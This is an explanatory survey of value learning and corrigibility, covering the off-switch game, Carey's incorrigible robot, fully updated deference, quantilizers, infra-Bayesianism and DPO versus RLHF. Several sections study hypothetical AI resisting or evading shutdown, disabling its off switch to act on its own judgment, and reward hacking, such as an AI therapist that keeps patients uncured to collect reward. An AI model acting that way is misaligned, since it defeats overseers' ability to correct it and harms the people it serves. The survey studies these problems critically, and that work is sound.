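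*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and may disobey them. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior average of the person's values does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better if the person isn't perfectly rational. The paper also simulates robots with wrong models, in a setting where the person's reward is a weighted sum of ten features of each action. A robot that didn't know about some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but eventually did as well as possible, so it is safer to include too many features than too few.

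They also found an advantage in replacing the posterior with a single estimate. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and uses the weights that make the observed orders most probable. If it is wrong about how noisy the person's choices are, all its estimated weights change by the same factor, so it still picks the same action. The Bayesian robot may pick a different one, because the assumed noise determines how much the orders count relative to the prior. This is a good reason to prefer a single estimate when the noise level is the main uncertainty.

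The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys a first order whenever any weights could make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues used this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often an estimate based on each order alone would have recommended it. If the estimate often would not have, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others' long-run performance.

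The check can't detect every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action forever, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

Carey's main example is a programming error. A parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. This robot is as uncertain about θ as it should be, but it prefers the risky action whatever it learns, and it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ = 1. These cases reduce the person's expected payoff by 2.5, which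 is more than all the other cases can add to it.

If the designer hard-wires the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation where the button works if it can. Carey considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes the working robots shut down too. A reward that only compensates the robot for what it would lose fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit.

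Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, so that shutdown works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. This departure from relying on value learning for everything is well justified, because a short piece of code is much easier to check than a prior over human values. The rest of the system must still have no reason to remove the module, a problem Carey left open.

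### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the plan only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then choose. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 15.4. If the robot could give up 1 unit of utility to learn U exactly from another source, disabling the switch would be worth 17.

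*Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital article, develops this into a general objection. An uncertain AI defers to people because they know something about its true objective that it doesn't. But it would do better to learn what they know by observing them, and then pursue the objective itself. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can act on what it learns later.

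The article considers making the AI believe that it can't learn people's values by watching them, but such an AI would have no reason to defer. It defers only because it thinks people's actions reflect their values, and anything that reflects those values is evidence about them. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the AI averages over it and then behaves as if it had a fixed objective. The AI seems to need to expect its own conclusions to be wrong even after it has allowed for that possibility, and the article offers no design for such an AI.

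*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has an interest in what people think only until it finds out the colour. The post also records a debate between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its prior had given every better one a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the prior excluded people's exact values, an AI whose objective gave them 99.9% of what they wanted would probably serve them far better than they could serve themselves. Russell also thought a rule for learning values was progress, just as an algorithm for finding square roots is progress over guessing them.

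Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would be simpler than a full description of human values, but he pointed out that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort, which may happen long before it is certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves a related limit: if a person's action is optimal under two goals, an observer who infers goals in the standard way can't become certain from that action which goal the person has, however rational the person is. Yudkowsky expected the average of the remaining hypotheses to be far from what people value, for any learning rule anyone could write down. If someone did find a correct rule, the AI would be safe to leave in charge, but people still couldn't correct it if the programmers had missed a line.

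The two sides disagree mainly about whether the prior can be wrong in a way that evidence won't fix. If evidence will fix any error in the prior, an AI that stops deferring does so because it knows enough to help, and people lose little. Otherwise, the AI's uncertainty protects people only from the mistakes that the prior allows for. Russell's 99.9% measures the final result, and nobody has shown how to write a prior that guarantees it. A nearly correct prior may not be enough, because small errors in a human model can produce large errors in the inferred values.

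### Worst-case rules

One response to an unreliable prior is to stop averaging over it. A maximin rule chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. An action's regret is how far its result falls short of the best that someone who knew the truth could achieve, and a minimax-regret rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. A learner can keep its posterior and apply either rule to the values that remain plausible.

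In the off-switch game, suppose that asking costs 1 and the person never makes a mistake:

| Option | Worst result if U is between −40 and 60 | Largest regret if U is between −40 and 60 | Largest regret if U is between 0 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ask first | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The maximin robot switches itself off, which guarantees a result of at least 0 but makes the robot useless. The minimax-regret robot asks, which guarantees a result within 1 of the best possible. Asking is the behaviour we want, and the designer didn't have to supply any probabilities to get it.

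But if the designer wrongly excludes negative values, the minimax-regret robot acts without asking, as the Bayesian one did. With a worst-case rule, the designer doesn't have to decide how likely each possibility is, but still has to list the possibilities, and omitting one does just as much damage.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a milder change, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximiser.

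MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that a quantilizer's expected cost, meaning harm that the utility function may have left out, is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This is because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. Suppose a person would take a certain disastrous action once in 1,000 decisions, and a flawed utility function ranks it highest. A maximiser always takes it, while a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% (q = 0.1) takes it once in 100 decisions. No rule that limits the cost in this way achieves higher expected utility.

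This guarantee is useful against misspecification because the designer doesn't need to know what the utility function has left out. But it does require ordinary actions to be reasonably safe. The base distribution therefore partly replaces a prior over values, and it may be easier to obtain because we can observe what people do.

The protection weakens over many decisions. If a robot quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 10%, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it was before quantilizing. Each action may look normal while the sequence does something no person would do. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the designer needs a distribution over plans. MIRI also notes that quantilizers perform badly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely high or low expected utility.

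### Asking when plausible policies disagree

The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed is Bayesian about policies but doesn't maximise anything. It asks the demonstrator for help when plausible policies disagree, without weighing the benefit of asking against any penalty. A small penalty for asking therefore doesn't affect whether it asks, though it was enough to make the robot with the wrong prior act.

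A parameter α determines which policies count as plausible. The imitator includes a policy if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all more probable ones. If the prior gives the demonstrator's true policy a probability of w, the chance that the imitator never drops it is at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance is at least 99.9%.

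As long as the true policy stays in the set, any event that would be sufficiently unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remains unlikely when the imitator acts. This includes disasters that nobody thought to list. The guarantee also holds when the learner cannot restart after a failure, whereas earlier guarantees for imitation assumed it could. It requires each action to have the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chooses it.

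The imitator asks less and less often, but the theorem allows the decline to take an extremely long time. It bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed probabilities of asking. In the travel-agency simulation, the bound exceeds 10⁵⁰ if all the policies start equally likely, although the imitator asked only a few hundred times.

This approach also partly answers the fully-updated-deference objection. When the imitator stops asking, it does roughly what the demonstrator would have done, whereas a value learner that stops asking maximises whatever utility function it has inferred. But this also means the imitator can't do much better than the demonstrator.

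If the true policy isn't among the candidates, the plausible policies may all make the same mistake, and the imitator won't ask. Cohen and colleagues concede that in many settings no candidate will match the demonstrator exactly, and that they can't offer general advice on setting α. The approach is also hard to apply to large neural networks, because ordinary training produces one network instead of a ranked set of alternatives. Training several doesn't necessarily help, since similar networks tend to make similar mistakes.

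### The complete class theorem

The strongest general argument for staying Bayesian comes from statistics and concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its expected loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. Nobody has a good reason to use a dominated rule if they can use the one that dominates it.

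Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any non-Bayesian decision rule there is a Bayesian rule whose risk is no higher in any state. Chaganty (1986) gives a version for finitely many states in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, where every undominated rule is Bayesian for some prior.

The proof is geometric. With two states, we can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in those states. Because a decision-maker can choose between rules at random, the points form a convex set. An undominated rule lies on the lower-left edge, where we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights that the prior puts on the two states.

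Suppose the robot's plan is worth either 60 or −40, and asking still lowers the value by 1. The minimax-regret robot asks, as would any Bayesian robot that gives harm a probability between 2.5% and 98.3%. The maximin robot switches itself off, as a Bayesian robot would if it were at least 98.3% sure of harm. So although it states no prior, it behaves as if it had a very pessimistic one. Chaganty shows that this happens generally, because under mild conditions some minimax rule is Bayesian for the prior that is hardest to do well under.

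The theorem also exposes a fault in applying minimax regret to one decision at a time. Suppose the robot can't ask and faces two plans that depend on the same unknown fact about the person. The first is worth 60 in the good case and −40 in the bad one, and the second is worth 20 or −80. If the robot may choose at random, applying minimax regret to each plan means carrying out the first with a probability of 60% and the second with a probability of 20%. Its expected total is then 40 in the good case and −40 in the bad one. A robot that carries out only the first plan gets 60 or −40, which is better in the good case and the same in the bad one. Any Bayesian robot that puts the probability of the bad case between 20% and 60% does this.

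For infinitely many states, the result needs more conditions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that the match between undominated and Bayesian rules already fails when the unknown is a finite list of real numbers. The match does hold if the set of possible values is compact (closed and bounded) and strong regularity conditions are met. Without compactness, regularity conditions can still ensure that the undominated rules are limits of Bayesian ones. A prior over human values is unlikely to be one of the simple cases.

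If a designer can't write down the right prior, the theorem offers a good test for rejecting rules but little help in choosing among the rest. The test doesn't reject the robot that never asks because it treats harm as impossible, even though that robot is dangerous. The robot is undominated because no rule does better than acting without asking when the plan is good. The theorem also takes the list of states and the losses as given, so it can't reveal that a state is missing, and it ignores how much computation a rule requires.

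The designer also does not have to start with a prior. A rule such as "never fall more than 1 short of the best result" may be easier to state and defend than a probability of harm, even if some prior would lead to the same behaviour. The designer can then work out which priors fit the rule and ask whether any of them is reasonable.

### Bayesian regret as a standard

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses Bayesian reasoning as a standard for judging algorithms that may not be Bayesian. An algorithm's regret in an environment is how far its score falls short of the best possible policy's. Bayesian regret is this shortfall averaged over a prior on environments. Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that approaches zero in the long run for some natural prior. She expects this to hold for deep learning too, although nobody yet knows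 how to describe the right prior for it.

On this view, a designer may drop explicit updating to save computation, but should still be able to specify a prior for which the algorithm does well. This demand is reasonable but hard to meet. Critics doubt that anyone can prove useful regret bounds for large neural networks, which might learn unintended goals. An algorithm with low average regret can also fail disastrously in an environment to which the prior assigns very low probability.

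Irreversible mistakes need separate treatment, because a learner that tries everything will eventually make one. Kosoy's proposals let the AI hand decisions to a person who is better at avoiding such mistakes. One proposal combines this delegation with quantilization. Suppose a well-calibrated person thinks they have at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. If the AI draws five samples from its model of what the person might do and picks the one it thinks best, the chance of disaster is at most about 5%, provided the model is accurate. The AI takes over only if it expects the improvement to outweigh the added risk.

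### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for worlds too complicated for any of the learner's hypotheses to describe completely. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it can predict some things and leave others open. For example, it might fix every second digit in a sequence at 0 and allow any pattern in the remaining digits. The learner judges a policy by its worst expected result within the set.

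The truth then only has to lie inside one of the sets, rather than match a single detailed hypothesis. If it does, and the agent can learn which set applies, the agent can aim to do at least as well in the long run as that set guarantees. The agent learns about what the set specifies and plans for the worst case in what it leaves open.

We can apply the same idea to the off-switch game with U between −40 and 60. The designer could consider every pattern of human mistakes in which the chance of error is at most 30%, whatever the plan is worth. In the worst case, waiting is worth 18 − 26 × 0.3 = 10.2, which is more than the 10 from acting. The robot therefore waits, and the designer doesn't need a detailed theory of human error.

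The designer does need to know that 30% is a safe limit. A larger limit would make the robot act without asking, and a smaller one might exclude the truth. The set also doesn't correct a prior that rules out the possibility that a plan is harmful, unless the designer widens that prior as well. Broader sets protect against more errors but make the worst case worse, so the agent may do very little. It is also unclear whether anyone can compute infra-Bayesian policies efficiently enough to use them in a capable AI system.

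## Direct preference optimization: training language models without a reward model

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually don't keep a probability distribution over what people want. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a single reward model (a network that scores answers) to the comparisons, and train the language model to earn high scores. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which leaves out the reward model too and adjusts the language model until its probabilities agree with the comparisons. The main argument for DPO was that it is easier, so it is a good test of Christiano's demand that an alternative should be simpler to build than what it replaces.

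### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to each prompt, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Comparing two answers is often easier and more reliable than scoring each one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

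To turn these choices into rewards, developers need a human model. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, it gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options. Only the difference between the rewards matters. If it is 0, people choose each answer half the time, and if it is 1, they choose the better answer 73% of the time.

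The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

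E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting policy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it. In this section, β is the strength of the penalty for moving, not the rationality coefficient. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind people compared, where the reward model is most accurate, and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples new answers throughout training and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

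### How the reward model drops out

The derivation of DPO starts from a known solution to this last problem. If the policy can assign any probabilities at all, the best one for a reward function r is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt, which would take far too much computation.

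Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels when we subtract:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

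The reward no longer appears. We can compute everything on the right from the language model and a frozen copy of its starting version, so we can train the language model itself to make the recorded choices probable. The loss is the average −log probability of the recorded choices, as it was for the reward model.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the probability of the preferred answer by about 7.4 (a log-ratio of +2) and cut that of the other answer to about 37% of its starting value (a log-ratio of −1). The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is σ(0.3), or about 0.57. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the prediction was 0.5. For the prediction to reach 90%, training would have to multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 3.5 billion. Small changes to the probability of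 each token (a word or part of a word) can produce this factor. In an answer of 200 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 12% is enough.

The formula for the best policy resembles Bayes' theorem, with the starting policy as the prior, but the resulting distribution is over answers rather than values. It doesn't represent uncertainty about what people want. RLHF fits one reward function by maximum likelihood, and DPO fits one policy in the same way, so neither keeps a posterior. Both methods are therefore non-Bayesian, but RLHF represents values explicitly, while DPO works at the policy level.

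DPO also keeps a model of how people's values produce their choices, which behavioural cloning does not need. It uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption as reward modelling. If annotators prefer long or flattering answers, both DPO and reward modelling treat those answers as better, and neither prevents the kind of manipulation that Williams and colleagues found in models trained on user feedback.

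### Whether it was easier

DPO takes much less work than RLHF because it is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons. RLHF involves training several models and repeatedly sampling answers, with settings that are hard to get right.

In the first tests, the simpler method also gave better results. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges who compared the two methods chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

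One result suggests that PPO performed below its potential in these tests. In a task of writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same distance from the starting policy, even when PPO could use the true reward function. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have been failing to optimise it.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much PPO depends on its settings. Their basic version of PPO cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. After they normalised the advantage estimates, used larger batches and gradually updated the reference model, the rate rose to 44.4%. This supports the claim that DPO is easier, but it also means early comparisons may have tested DPO against badly tuned PPO.

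With PPO tuned, Xu and colleagues found that it did better than DPO:

| Test | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, judged by GPT-4 (28% ties) | Preferred in 42% of comparisons | Preferred in 30% |
| Share of responses that were safe, from the same starting model | 99.5% | 55.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | 22.4% | 0.0% |

On the programming problems, the model solved 15.2% before either kind of training, and after DPO it produced meaningless code. This result is the most dramatic but the least relevant here, because PPO's reward came from running the code on test cases, not from a model of human preferences. It therefore doesn't show that learning a reward from people works better.

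DPO's safety rate depended heavily on the training data. It rose to 71.8% when Xu and colleagues trained the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset before applying DPO. Repeated rounds of DPO, in which the model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them, raised it to 99.9%, although the resulting model's answers were less helpful than PPO's.

They illustrated DPO's weakness with an example of three possible answers. The starting policy gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. In the only human comparison, the first answer beat the second. DPO's loss is minimized whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes it. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its penalty rules out any answer that the starting policy never gives. DPO's formula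 also contains the starting policy, but applies it only to the answers in the comparisons.

### When the two methods agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why a reward model should help at all, since it is trained only on the comparisons and can't contain more information about people than the comparisons do. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, the optimisation is exact, and the language model can express the best policy.

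They then tried to reproduce these conditions in practice. They trained small language models to summarise forum posts, using DPO for both methods so that differences between DPO and PPO couldn't affect the result. They trained one version directly on the original comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the language model, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair. The version with the reward model consistently had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data.

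Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the results, so the extra data from sampling was not the explanation. Swamy and colleagues think the reward model helps because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer comparisons to learn a simple rule for judging summaries. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO has to search directly among all possible policies for one that writes good summaries.

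If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the reward model improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point. In the second, the score measured how closely a summary matched the words of a particular human-written one, so judging well would require knowing that summary, and a model that knew it could copy it. Here the reward model gave no improvement. These are good tests, but both involved summarisation and fairly small models.

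The argument resembles Ng and Russell's point that reward functions are compact. A simpler object takes less data to learn, so designers have a reason to represent values explicitly even when they don't intend to move the system to a new environment.

How many fewer comparisons a reward model needs than DPO depends on how simple the reward is. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce its error to roughly (k log d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the first expression is about a hundred times the second, ignoring constants.

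Shi and colleagues also worked out what happens with unlimited data when one of the models is too limited to represent the right answer:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best behaviour | Both methods are optimal | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy can't | RLHF does at least as well | Either may do better |

A developer with a small reward model and a very capable language model therefore has a reason to prefer DPO. But if the language model can't represent the ideal policy, RLHF can find the best policy the model can represent, whereas DPO may not.

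Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example of how badly this can turn out. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so they are equally likely at the starting value, θ = 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, and people usually prefer the first. To fit these comparisons, DPO raises θ, which makes the first answer more likely but the second, the best of the three, less likely.

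With β = 10, the probabilities become about 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.97. More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help. RLHF would lower θ instead, because it adjusts θ based on the average reward over all three answers. The cause is misspecification, as in Alice's case. Gopalan and colleagues propose correcting for this by adding extra variables to DPO's loss, and in their tests the modified method matched people's preferences better than DPO did.

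### What developers use

Developers of the most capable models have mostly kept the reward model. Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reward models and PPO, while DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks. In 2025 Swamy and colleagues still found that almost all of the strongest models used the two-stage method. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from answers they generated during training rather than from a fixed dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, presents a reward model followed by penalised reinforcement learning as the standard method.

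DPO remains useful where sampling during training would cost too much. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it to train an AI agent for research tasks, avoiding the expense of reinforcement learning. The training data was about 21,000 pairs of attempts, scored by another language model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) notes that other AI models now frequently produce or filter preference data. In such cases the Bradley-Terry formula describes an AI judge's choices, and the developer has to assess separately how well that judge represents people.

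The two methods have also become more alike. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) examines a version of DPO in which the language model keeps writing new answers and a separately trained preference model picks the best and worst of them. This version consistently beat ordinary DPO, and the preference model judged new answers more accurately than the preferences implied by DPO's own probabilities did. But this version brings back a separate preference model and sampling during training, which were most of what DPO had removed.

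DPO therefore partly meets Christiano's demand. It is easier to run, but developers who want the best results often have to give up much of that simplicity. It is no easier in the sense that mattered most to Christiano and Armstrong, because it needs the same assumptions about how people's choices reflect their values.

### Reward or advantage

A better reason than convenience for working at the policy level is that people comparing two pieces of behaviour may be judging how good the decisions were rather than how much immediate reward they produced.

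*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner and no reward anywhere else. A person watches one short clip of the robot moving towards the treasure and another of it moving away. The robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, so both have a total reward of zero. The standard method assumes that people compare these totals, so it predicts that the person has no preference, but a real person would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

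*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) calls the standard assumption the partial-return model and contrasts it with a regret model from Bradley Knox and colleagues, in which people judge how far each action fell short of the best one. We can express this with the advantage of an action,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* has the same meaning as in the noisy-rationality formula, and V* is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts optimally from the start. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse ones have negative advantages. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 and lies three steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. A step towards it has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of about −0.15.

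If people compare advantages, a policy is a natural thing to learn from their choices. An agent that knows the advantages only has to pick the action with the highest one, without any planning. The connection is exact in a common form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. As Swamy and colleagues set out, the optimal policy is then

π*(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)) / Z(s)

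so log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − log Z(s). The term log Z(s) plays the part of V*(s), which means that the logarithm of the policy is itself an advantage. A designer can therefore fit the policy's log-probabilities directly to people's comparisons.

### When a means becomes an end

Confusing immediate reward with future prospects can have serious consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook more vegetables if the person likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if they only want to be healthy.

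They then describe an agent that moves between three states. In the common state it earns no reward, and each attempt to leave for the intermediate state succeeds with a small probability ε. In the intermediate state it earns −1 per step and can either stay or move to the goal. At the goal it earns a large reward M, then returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward function is right everywhere except in the intermediate state, which it scores at 5 because people are pleased to see the agent get there. Under the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns about 1.03 on average. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

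Reward learning can produce a much larger error than this. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose between single steps based on their prospects after each step, but the learner assumes they are comparing immediate rewards, the learned reward equals the value function V* plus a constant. In the example, the learned reward would be about 97 for the intermediate state and about 99 for the goal, relative to the common state. Unlimited data would not correct this, because the learner misinterprets the choices.

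Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which begins treatment by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute. If the reward function gives reward for this step in itself, the therapist can keep collecting reward from short exercises and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming.

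Mistaking the advantage for the reward is less dangerous in theory. The best action has an advantage of 0 and the others are negative, so an agent that adds up advantages gets the highest total by acting optimally. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues made this point in 2024, but also found that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned advantages were approximate. A small positive error on an action that the agent can repeat may make it keep repeating that action. Using the advantages directly as a policy avoids this, because the agent never adds them up.

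This is a principled reason for a policy-level method, but it matters little when people compare two complete answers to one prompt. There are no later steps in that case, so the advantage differs from the reward only by a constant, which cancels. It matters much more for agents that take many steps, but learned advantages, like copied policies, go out of date when the environment changes.

A designer can also keep the reward function and improve the human model. Van Roy describes a version, which he developed with Marklund, that scores each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends:

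score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

The learner estimates r and V together from people's choices. The confusion between rewards and advantages is therefore a problem with one particular likelihood, and designers can respond either by learning a policy or by using a better likelihood.

### What the missing posterior costs

Both RLHF and DPO usually combine the choices of many annotators as if they came from one person. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer a blunt answer and 40% find it deeply hurtful. Each comparison records which answer someone chose but not how strongly they felt, so the fitted reward for the blunt answer is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Swamy and colleagues add that the combined preferences can be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no Bradley-Terry reward can represent.

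A posterior alone would not solve this problem. If a Bayesian learner also assumed that everyone shared one reward function, more data would only make it more confident in the same misleading average. Its model would need to let annotators differ in ways it can't observe. A Bayesian model can naturally represent these hidden differences, but the designer still has to include them.

Over-optimisation is a clearer cost of relying on one estimate. A reward model can be accurate for typical answers but far too generous to a few unusual ones, and strong optimisation finds those. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score,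 which might measure how confident an answer sounds. If the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The best policy under the RLHF objective then depends on the penalty:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Moderate optimisation (β = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
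| Strong optimisation (β = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation improves the answers because the reward model scores the two common ones correctly. Strong optimisation makes the answers much worse than they were at the start. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the example from Xu and colleagues shows that it can also shift probability to answers that nobody has judged.

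Keeping more than one hypothesis can help here. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to the flawed reward function and one that measures true quality. The first answer then has an average reward of 0.72 and the third 0.52, so the learner prefers the first however strongly it optimises. But averaging doesn't correct the error if every hypothesis includes the spurious score.

Ensembles have the same weakness. These are sets of reward models trained separately so that disagreement between them can serve as a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

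Computing a full posterior over a large network's parameters takes too much computation. Even a simple Gaussian approximation needs a table with one entry for every pair of parameters, or a trillion entries for a million parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a posterior over a much smaller number of directions in which the parameters can vary. They update this posterior after each comparison and use it to choose the next comparison. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than ensembles and other approximate Bayesian methods, and it ran much faster. Policies trained on its rewards performed about as well as those trained on the other methods' rewards. They did not test it on language models.

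The posterior is most useful for deciding what to ask, because a comparison gives at most one bit of information and people's time is limited. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has watched someone demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee. The person was careful around a laptop but paid little attention to how close the cup came to other people. The robot stays confident about the laptop but becomes fully uncertain about how much the distance to people matters, so it asks the person to compare two paths that differ mainly in that distance and tells them what to look at.

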